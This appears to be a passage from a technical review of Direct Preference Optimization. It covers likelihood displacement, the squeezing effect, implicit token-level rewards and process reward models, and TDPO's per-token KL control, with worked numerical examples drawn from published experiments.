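These figures describe a single update and ignore interactions between positions. The balance worsens as the model learns the number. Once 15 has a probability of 0.95 and 30 has 0.02, the gain at that position is only 0.07, and a single later token can outweigh it if the other values stay the same. The explanation assumes that the network makes different predictions in the two contexts, but that an update in one also affects the other. If the network treated the contexts as identical, its predictions would match and the pushes would cancel.

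Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer's log-probability rose. When both answers continued with "sentiment", it fell, and it fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words were almost the same. This supports the account of where the probability is lost. But in both cases with extra words, $g_w \cdot g_l$ remained small enough that the first-order formula predicted a rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation was too loose.

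### How probability can move to the opposite answer

Text that the two answers share after the point where they differ cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found that the preferred answer can lose probability even when each answer is a single token. They trained three models, each on one prompt at a time, to prefer one word to another. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

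Correct text can lose probability because of how the network computes logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and a token's logit is the inner product of that embedding and the token's own vector. Taken alone, the DPO loss for a one-token pair would only raise the chosen token's logit and lower the rejected token's. But the network can do this by changing the hidden embedding, which affects every token's logit. The embedding moves along $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so the logit of any token $v$ changes in proportion to $W_v \cdot (W_w - W_l)$.

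Suppose each word's vector is a single number for how negative the word is: 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Then $W_w - W_l$ is −0.5. The logit of "No" changes by −0.5, that of "Never" by −0.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both because the model has learned to be less negative. The same thing can happen with real vectors, which have thousands of components, when two words share most of their meaning.

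For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected answers. The score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$, and a higher score predicts more displacement. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different parts of the score's range. Chosen answers lost the most probability in the sets with the highest scores and gained probability in the sets with the lowest. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement. This counts against a general rule that displacement comes from pairs with few differing tokens. However, these were ordinary chat pairs, and few of them may have been as similar as two solutions that differ in one number.

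The most serious harm came in an experiment where Razin and colleagues had each model write two replies to unsafe prompts and trained it to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both replies were refusals and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. The rates fell similarly on prompts outside the training set. Training on only pairs of two refusals, or only pairs of two compliant replies, was enough to cause the drop.

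### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identified another route by which good text loses probability. Since penalising a token raises the others' logits in proportion to their probabilities, the most likely token gets the largest boost. The less likely alternatives can then lose probability even though their logits rose. Here is the effect of one large step against a token with a probability of 0.01:

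| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second choice | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| Third choice | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability fell by less than 0.01, but the most likely token's probability rose by 0.10, and nearly all of that gain came from tokens that were not in the training pair. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely and one token was already much more likely than the others. At the first token where the two answers differ, training on the chosen answer cancels the boost that lowering the rejected token gives to other tokens. After that, the two answers no longer share the same preceding text, so the boost is not cancelled, and the effect can spread from the rejected answer's contexts to others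 through the shared parameters.

To see where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland fed models the chosen answers and added up the log-probability of the most likely token at each position. Over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO, this total rose from −113 to −63, while the log-probability of every answer they tracked fell. Probability was concentrating on the model's most likely tokens, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after long DPO training.

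People or other models wrote the answers in these experiments, so the model being trained gave many of their tokens low probability. Squeezing should be weaker for answers sampled from the model itself. Later work also attributes the effect to the rejected answer's gradient. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected answers that yield little loss but still produce large, noisy gradients. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces it to penalties that act along directions in which the loss curves sharply.

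### Starting from a model tuned on the chosen answers

Some decline may follow from the usual order of training. Trainers often fine-tune a model to imitate the chosen answers and then use the result as DPO's reference model. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio over the reference model's own answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

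This average therefore falls below zero as soon as the policy changes. For example, if the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the policy moves to 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51. If the reference model imitates the chosen answers well, the text it produces is distributed like them, so the average log-ratio of the chosen answers must fall too.

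Rafailov and colleagues checked this on summaries of Reddit posts. When the model was first fine-tuned on the chosen answers, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fell. Without that step, the rewards showed little trend on average, and those of the chosen answers stayed above zero. The argument explains why a modest decline need not be a sign of failure, but it doesn't establish which text gains probability. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped fine-tuning on the chosen answers, so that step isn't necessary for displacement to occur.

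### Remedies and their costs

DPO-Positive, the method Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form Yuan and colleagues give, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(u - \lambda \max(0,\, -s_\theta(y_w))\big)$$

where $s_\theta(y_w)$ is the chosen answer's summed log-ratio and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example that opened this section, $u$ is 2 and the chosen answer has lost 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value inside $\sigma$ drops from 2 to −0.5 and the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.974. While the penalty applies, each chosen token's coefficient contains $\beta + \lambda = 0.6$ instead of 0.1. The shared prefix therefore no longer cancels, and training pushes it up. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarise with DPO-Positive, the chosen answers' log-probability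 rose consistently.

However, a higher probability for the chosen answers does not guarantee better output. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings by Shi and colleagues that neither a higher reward for chosen answers nor a wider margin necessarily improves performance. A remedy therefore has to be tested on the text the model generates.

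In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues changed the loss by adding an ordinary imitation term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. This prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more.

An imitation term also protects only the text it covers. Ye Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with such a term and a length-normalised form of DPO. The implicit reward of the chosen answers barely changed, and over 96% of the margin came from making rejected answers less likely. Accuracy held steady on extracting details from financial filings and fell by 3.5 points on writing structured tool calls. It fell by 30 points on sorting queries into categories,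 a task absent from the preference data, where the correct labels lost 1.47 in log-probability per token. Yuan did not run a version without the imitation term, so the experiment doesn't show whether the term reduced the damage or added to it.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers less unlikely, which weakens the squeezing effect when DPO penalises them. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the standard model before DPO, 65% after two epochs of DPO and 69% after four. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47%, 52% and 60%. The model is slightly worse before DPO because it has learned to imitate worse answers.

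In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show that the DPO loss is also consistent with a flawed objective that applies the KL penalty only to answers in the training data. If $t$ is an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, the penalty for that answer is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. The objective therefore favours lowering the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, provided some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. Their method, SquaredPO, changes the penalty to $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where the answer's probability is the same as under the reference model.

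After one epoch, chosen answers had lost less probability under SquaredPO than under DPO, and the gap widened with more training. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Summary quality differed clearly only from the second epoch on. After one epoch, summaries from the DPO model beat the original model's 51.8% of the time, and those from the SquaredPO model 50.8%, a difference within the noise. After four epochs, the win rates were 34.7% for DPO and 51.0% for SquaredPO. Stopping DPO early would have avoided most of this harm without a new loss function.

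### Pairs of single steps

Methods that compare single steps use similar pairs, since both steps continue the same correct reasoning. The accounts above make different predictions for these pairs. Ending the answers at the step removes most of the text after the error, where Pal and colleagues located the drop in probability. In the worked case, a step that ends five tokens after the number still gains $0.9 - 5 \times 0.08 = 0.5$ on the first update, even with $\kappa = 1$. Yuan and colleagues prove that when two answers differ only in their last token, the chosen answer's last token gains probability. The proof assumes that training changes only the network's final layer and that the model's probability is spread evenly over several tokens.

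In Razin and colleagues' experiments, correct responses lost probability even when they were one word long, so training on short steps may not prevent the problem. The correct and faulty versions of a step follow the same text and often use the same notation, so their hidden embeddings may well be similar. If the correct "15" and the faulty "30" have similar embeddings, penalising "30" could also lower the probability of "15" and raise that of some third number. Almost any third number would be wrong, whereas a shift from "Therefore" to "So" would be harmless. Trainers can check for this by tracking the log-probability of the correct step as well as the margin, and by sampling the model's output to see what it now writes instead.

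## Whether a DPO-trained model can tell which tokens were wrong

A single DPO update penalises the right and wrong tokens of a rejected answer together, but over thousands of pairs the wrong tokens may still lose more probability. The trained model could then detect errors without a separate detector. One would compute the implicit reward of each token in an answer ($\beta$ times its log-ratio) and look for the lowest values. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect these values to be informative, and report a small first test.

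### Each token as an action

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one decision, whereas Rafailov and colleagues treat each token as a decision. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token to append. Each action can earn a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and judges compare answers by their total reward.

Reinforcement learning describes a half-finished answer with three quantities. The value $V^*(s)$ is the reward the best policy can still expect from state $s$, after subtracting the KL penalty. $Q^*(s, a)$ is the same expectation once the policy has committed to token $a$. The advantage, $Q^* - V^*$, is how much that token improves or worsens the prospects. In symbols,

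$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}), \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{Q^*(s_t, a)/\beta}$$

with $V^* = 0$ once the answer has ended. (Rafailov and colleagues fold the reference model's log-probability into $Q^*$. Keeping it separate leads to the same result.) The best policy reweights the reference model's probability for each token by $e^{(Q^* - V^*)/\beta}$, just as the earlier formula reweighted whole answers. Taking logarithms gives

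$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The left side is the token's implicit reward and the middle is its advantage, so the two are equal. When one adds up the right side over an answer of $T$ tokens, every value except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_0)$$

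The remaining value, $V^*(s_0)$, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did. This leaves the ordinary DPO loss, so training is unchanged. The derivation adds an interpretation of the trained model's log-ratios, and that interpretation is exact only if training has found the best policy.

In the modular arithmetic problem, suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. If the reference model would go on to a correct answer with probability $p$, the value at that point works out as $\beta \log(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta})$. Some invented probabilities show where the blame would go:

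| Text so far | $p$ | Advantage, $\beta = 1$ | Advantage, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.50 | – | – |
| Up to the last equals sign in step 4 | 0.60 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| "30" added | 0.02 | −0.67 | −0.34 |
| Rest of the answer, ending in 6 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.61 |

With $\beta = 1$, nearly all the blame falls on "30", and the valid inferences drawn from it get almost none. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty is so weak that the best policy would nearly always go back and correct the slip, so most of the blame falls on the text after "30", which fails to correct it. Even a perfectly trained DPO model therefore need not give its lowest reward to the first error. Whether it does depends on the size of the reward relative to $\beta$.

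### What the preferences leave open

Many different token rewards produce the same preferences. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each partial text and is zero for finished answers, and define

$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The added terms telescope too, so the total reward of every answer to a prompt changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Researchers call adding such terms potential-based reward shaping. One judge might deduct a point on reading "30", and another only on reaching the wrong final answer. Both would have the same preferences, so no number of preference pairs could show which judge had labelled them.

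The form of DPO's implicit reward picks out one of these equivalent versions. The policy's probabilities at each position must add up to one, so the implicit rewards must satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s, a)/\beta} = 1$$

for every partial text $s$. That is one condition per partial text, just enough to fix $\Phi$. If training found the right probability for every possible answer, each token's implicit reward would follow. But the data contain only a few answers to each prompt, so the division of credit in practice depends on how the network generalises from them. A low implicit reward isn't proof of an error either, because chosen answers can also lose probability during DPO. One has to compare tokens with one another.

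### Three altered summaries

Rafailov and colleagues made such a comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, using a DPO-trained version of the language model Pythia 2.8B. In one post, a job applicant who had named a salary range of 38k to 45k was offered 38k for an entry-level position and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary and introduced two errors, changing the offer to 250k and the job to a management position. They then coloured each token by its implicit reward.

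The altered tokens stood out, while most of the others had similar values in both versions. The model also identified "management position", which came after the false salary, so the first error had not distorted the scores of all the later tokens. In two more examples, the model identified an invented "busted knee" in a summary about running and an "iPhone" in a summary about choosing a camera.

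These are three hand-picked cases, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies. The inserted errors may also have been easy to find. A salary of 250k clashes with the post, so the reference model probably already gave it a low probability. DPO tends to concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely, which alone would give unlikely tokens low log-ratios. A useful control would check whether the reference model's probabilities picked out the same words. A model's own errors are harder to find, since it gave those tokens enough probability to generate them.

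### Step scores from whole-answer labels

Mathematics allows larger tests because researchers can check final answers automatically. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on whole solutions labelled correct or incorrect, then scored each step by its summed implicit reward. They call the result an implicit process reward model. Unlike an ordinary process reward model, it doesn't need a label for every step.

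Their justification is an identity. Let $y_{\le t}$ be a solution up to step $t$, and let $r_\theta(y)$ be the implicit reward of a complete solution. Then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[e^{\,r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The right side is a kind of average of the scores the trained model would give the finished solution, taken over all the ways the reference model might finish it. It lies between the ordinary average and the score of the best completion, approaching the first when $\beta$ is large and the second when $\beta$ is small. A step's score is the change in this quantity from one step to the next. Sampling completions is unnecessary because the model's probabilities already contain the average.

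However, the identity follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that a model's step scores agree with its own scores for complete solutions, but not that those scores are right. To score a half-finished solution well, the model must accurately judge all the completions the reference model is likely to write from there, including ones unlike anything in the training data.

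Yuan and colleagues tested their models by best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores every step, and the solution with the highest minimum step score becomes the answer. They trained on eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems and averaged accuracy over three generators and three values of N. The DPO-trained model reached 50.4%. A process reward model trained on the same problems with the Math-Shepherd method, which labels a step by sampling completions from it, reached 47.8% and needed far more computation. The untrained starting model, which ranked solutions by its own probabilities, reached 45.8%. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve accuracy, but Yuan and colleagues warn that those labels are noisy and that a better training method might make use of them.

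A model can rank solutions well mainly from their final answers, without finding the wrong step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) examines this in several models, including EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, two implicit process reward models from the PRIME reinforcement learning project. Both gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were often scoring outcomes.

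The same paper tests whether models can find the wrong step in solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The two EurusPRM models found it in 23.5% and 27.4% of cases, averaged over four benchmarks. A model of similar size trained on human step labels found it in 38.2%, and the paper's own model, the best of that size, found it in 53.9%. But the Math-Shepherd model, which was trained on step labels estimated by sampling, found it in only 13.9%. Step labels are therefore not enough if they reflect the chance of a correct final answer.

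These cases are especially hard for models that learn from outcomes. If two mistakes cancel, or a false remark doesn't affect the rest of the calculation, a whole-answer label marks the solution as correct. A step that doesn't lower the chance of success has no negative advantage, so a model could estimate advantages perfectly and still miss it. The slip in the modular arithmetic problem did change the final answer, so the EurusPRM results are weak evidence about slips of that kind. They are stronger evidence that an implicit reward can't replace checking the reasoning.

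Even if DPO teaches a model to recognise bad solutions, the model may not get better at avoiding them. Yuan and colleagues had their reward models solve problems directly. The starting model solved 45.2% of them, while the version trained with DPO, their best ranker, solved only 25.8%. A version trained with KTO, a related method that learns from unpaired answers, was the worst ranker but solved 46.6%.

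### Implicit rewards as a training signal

A more demanding test is to train a second model on the token scores. If the scores identify the tokens that mattered, this model should learn more than one trained on a single score for the whole answer. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison and also examined the scores of individual tokens. In the example it shows, a solution to a school-level word problem, the DPO-trained model gave large rewards to line breaks in both the chosen and the rejected answer. Its scores did not pick out the amounts of money on which the solution depended, including a wrong one.

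Chen and colleagues blame the use of a token's probability both to predict what text comes next and to measure how good that text is. These uses conflict when a model gives a wrong token a high probability. Chen and colleagues add that subtracting the reference model's log-probability can produce extreme values. Their alternative, Q-RM, is trained on the same kind of preference pairs but gives each token a score that doesn't also have to serve as a probability for generating text.

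They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with several reward models, each built from the same 70-billion-parameter model and the same data. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, under two reinforcement learning algorithms:

| Source of reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| Implicit rewards from DPO | 48.0 | 47.6 |
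| Implicit process reward model, as in Yuan and colleagues | 47.0 | 46.7 |
| Q-RM | 52.6 | 53.3 |

The starting model scored 45.3, and ordinary DPO, with no separate reward model, scored 49.0. DPO's token rewards did better than the whole-answer score under one algorithm and worse under the other, so their hundreds of scores per answer had no consistent advantage over a single score. Q-RM's lead suggests that preference pairs contain useful information about tokens and that DPO's implicit rewards miss some of it. Part of the lead may come from PPO using Q-RM's scores directly as estimates of future reward instead of adding up rewards over later tokens.

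Ranking accuracy again predicted policy performance poorly. On GSM8K, both the whole-answer model and the DPO model were better than Q-RM at telling correct from incorrect solutions, but policies trained on their rewards did worse than those trained on Q-RM's.

There is also some sign in chat tasks that DPO's division of credit can be improved. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, accept that DPO learns token rewards but argue that these rewards lack direct guidance. They ask a language model to rewrite an answer, once to make it better and once to make it worse, and compare the probability of each original token under the two instructions. Using that comparison to adjust the implicit rewards during training raised win rates above DPO's by up to 3.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 4.4 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. The gain doesn't prove that DPO's division was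 wrong, since the rewriting instructions also add information about what makes an answer good.

### Rewards that attach to wording

Implicit rewards seem to depend heavily on exact wording, which is one reason to doubt that they can locate errors in new text. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which add an output layer that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same data and loss.

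In a controlled experiment, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, using four hand-written examples of each. Both kinds of model ranked these original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models almost always preferred the wrong meaning when the wording was new. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the way training shifts probability between tokens. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that could fill the same place, and it can lower synonyms more than words with the opposite meaning.

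Ordinary preference data gave less extreme results. The table shows accuracy at ranking pairs after training on chat data:

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Implicit models did better than explicit models on mathematics and code, so they don't generalise worse everywhere. But after training on one set of mathematics problems, they fell to 51.5% on another set, where the explicit models reached 98.8%.

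These experiments scored complete answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about single tokens. But a model that relies on wording would have particular trouble with arithmetic errors, which it can recognise only by checking a number against the calculation before it.

Razin and colleagues also tested the common explanation that an implicit reward model does worse because it must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. They trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new examples but produced no valid cycles itself. An implicit reward can therefore be accurate even when the model cannot do the task, provided the model learns the right distinction from its training data.

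### How much whole-answer labels can teach

The failures might be due to the labels or to the method. If judgements of whole answers contain too little information about individual steps, no improvement to DPO can fix that. Early evidence favoured step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step labels were better at picking the best of 500 solutions than models trained on outcomes, at every amount of data tested.

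Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, outcome labels need only moderately more data. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in a solution add up to its observed total, and then hands these fitted rewards to an algorithm designed for step labels. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected reward according to the fitted step rewards. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

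$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of labelled solutions, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than the policy that wrote the data. The data must also exist before training starts. Jia and colleagues prove similar bounds for preference pairs, including one for DPO.

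The proof uses states that many routes pass through to show that the fitted rewards cannot get every total right while making large errors that cancel, such as +1 on an early step and −1 on a later one. For example, a robot can reach the same doorway by several paths and leave it by several others. The error on each path in would have to cancel the error on every path out, so all paths into the doorway must have nearly the same error.

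Text lacks such crossings because the state includes everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level DPO, $C$ essentially becomes a ratio of whole-answer probabilities, which can grow quickly with length. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens just 10% more likely than the policy that generated the data did, the ratio is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, and the amount of data the bound requires grows in proportion. A network that represents equivalent partial solutions alike might need less data, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

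"Moderately more" can also include large differences, because the theorem ignores factors that are polynomial in the number of steps, and its bound lets the data requirement grow with $H^3$. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for learning to verify chains of $n$ steps, outcome labels require about $n / \ln n$ times as many examples, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The two results are compatible.

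The theorem of Jia and colleagues guarantees that the fitted rewards evaluate policies correctly, but not that they mark the right steps. In the robot example, all paths into the doorway may share the same reward error as long as every path out has the opposite one, which is the freedom that $\Phi$ describes. A fitted reward could therefore put the whole penalty for the slip on the last line of the solution and still satisfy the theorem.

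A second result is more favourable to DPO. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards preserves the best policy, whereas using its Q-values can lead to a policy that falls short of the optimum by at least a third of the maximum reward. Adding up Q-values counts the same expected success again at every step. DPO's implicit rewards have the form of advantages, so they are a sound type of step reward even where their values are inaccurate.

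### Weighing the two readings

The exact mathematical link between log-ratios and advantages, the altered summaries, and how well implicit models rank solutions after training on easily collected labels all suggest that a DPO-trained model can tell which tokens were wrong. The mathematical link establishes what an ideally trained model would contain. The ranking results show that real models learn something useful, but much of it may concern final answers. The only direct evidence that ordinary DPO lowers the reward of wrong tokens in particular therefore comes from three altered summaries.

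The sceptical evidence is broader, but it is also indirect. The EurusPRM tests used solutions with correct final answers, Chen and colleagues' line-break example is a single case, and Razin and colleagues scored whole answers. Even so, this evidence makes it unlikely that a DPO-trained model could reliably identify the error in step 4. Such a model is more likely to give low rewards to faults with recognisable wording, such as a stock refusal or an implausible job title, and to score arithmetic errors unreliably.

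In a fairly simple direct test, people would mark the first error in each of the model's own wrong solutions, and researchers would count how often the lowest implicit reward fell there. They would need to compare this count with how often the reference model's least probable token fell in the same place. The test should cover several values of $\beta$, since a small $\beta$ can shift the blame to later steps even in theory. Researchers could also track the rewards during training, as Se-DPO, a later token-weighting method, does.

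## TDPO: controlling drift at every token

DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model only at the tokens that appear in the two answers. A log-ratio of −2 at some position shows that one token has lost probability, but not where the probability went. Zeng and colleagues designed TDPO after measuring the change more fully. At each position of an answer, they compared the two models' distributions over the whole vocabulary, and then added up the differences. The total is the sequential KL divergence, or sequential KL:

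$$K(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The dot stands for every possible next token. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model with DPO to write positive film reviews, $K(y)$ grew much faster on rejected answers than on chosen ones. They argue that this drift harms the model's command of language and the variety of its output.

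They suspect that the cause is the form of KL penalty behind DPO. $K(y)$ puts the reference model first, an order called forward KL, while DPO's derivation puts the policy first, which is reverse KL. Suppose the reference model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy increasingly favours one of them:

| Policy's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
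| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

As the probability of the second continuation approaches zero, reverse KL levels off at log 2, or 0.69, while forward KL keeps growing. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) had derived versions of DPO for several other divergences. The forward KL version gave the most varied text but had the lowest accuracy on preference data. TDPO instead keeps DPO's log-ratios and adds forward KL at every token.

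### An objective for one token at a time

The derivation starts from a partial answer $s$, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far, and considers only the choice of the next token $a$. Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a)$ be the expected reward if the policy writes $a$ and the reference model writes everything after it. Let $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the average of $Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a)$ over the reference model's own choices of $a$. Their difference, $A_{\text{ref}}(s, a)$, is the reference model's advantage for that token. Zeng and colleagues look for the next-token distribution that solves

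$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s, a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big]$$

"Token-level Direct Preference Optimization" draws on trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that improves a policy through limited changes. It also proves that if the average advantage of a policy's next tokens is at least zero at every partial answer, the policy's expected reward is at least as high as the reference model's.

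This objective has the same form as the one for whole answers, and so does its solution:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

In DPO the normalising term depended only on the prompt and cancelled between the two answers. Here $Z(s)$ depends on the partial answer, which differs between them, so it does not cancel in that way. But it is the same for every token at a given position, so it drops out when one subtracts the average $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ from $Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a)$. The subtraction also leaves behind the log-ratio averaged over the reference model's choices, which is minus the forward KL. The result is

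$$A_{\text{ref}}(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big]$$

The last step applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole answers. As in the token-level derivation of DPO, the intermediate values cancel within each answer and the value at the prompt cancels between the two, so the preference probability depends only on the two sums of advantages. Each sum is $\beta$ times the answer's summed log-ratio plus $\beta$ times its sequential KL.

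### Why ordinary DPO has no such term

The derivation in *From r to Q* has no KL term because Rafailov and colleagues assume that the best policy, rather than the reference model, writes the rest of the answer. Their value $V^*$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of an average of exponentials. This equals the normalising term, so subtracting it leaves only the log-ratio. TDPO instead subtracts a plain average, which is lower than $V^*$, and the difference between the two is the KL term.

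For example, suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two tokens with $Q_{\text{ref}}$ values of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The plain average is 0.50 and the logarithmic average is 0.62. The resulting policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and its forward KL from the reference model is 0.12, the difference between the two averages.

The KL term therefore comes from aiming at a different policy, not from correcting a mistake in DPO, and that policy generally isn't the best one under the original objective. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for methods that steer a frozen model with its own $Q_{\text{ref}}$ values. The paper does not discuss TDPO, but TDPO's target policy has the same formula. In the paper's example, one opening always leads to a reward of 0.1. Another leads to a reward of 1 if the model completes it successfully and 0 if it fails,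 and the reference model succeeds only 5% of the time. If the reference model picks each opening half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives the first opening a probability of 62%. The best policy picks the second 99.8% of the time, because it also learns to complete that opening successfully.

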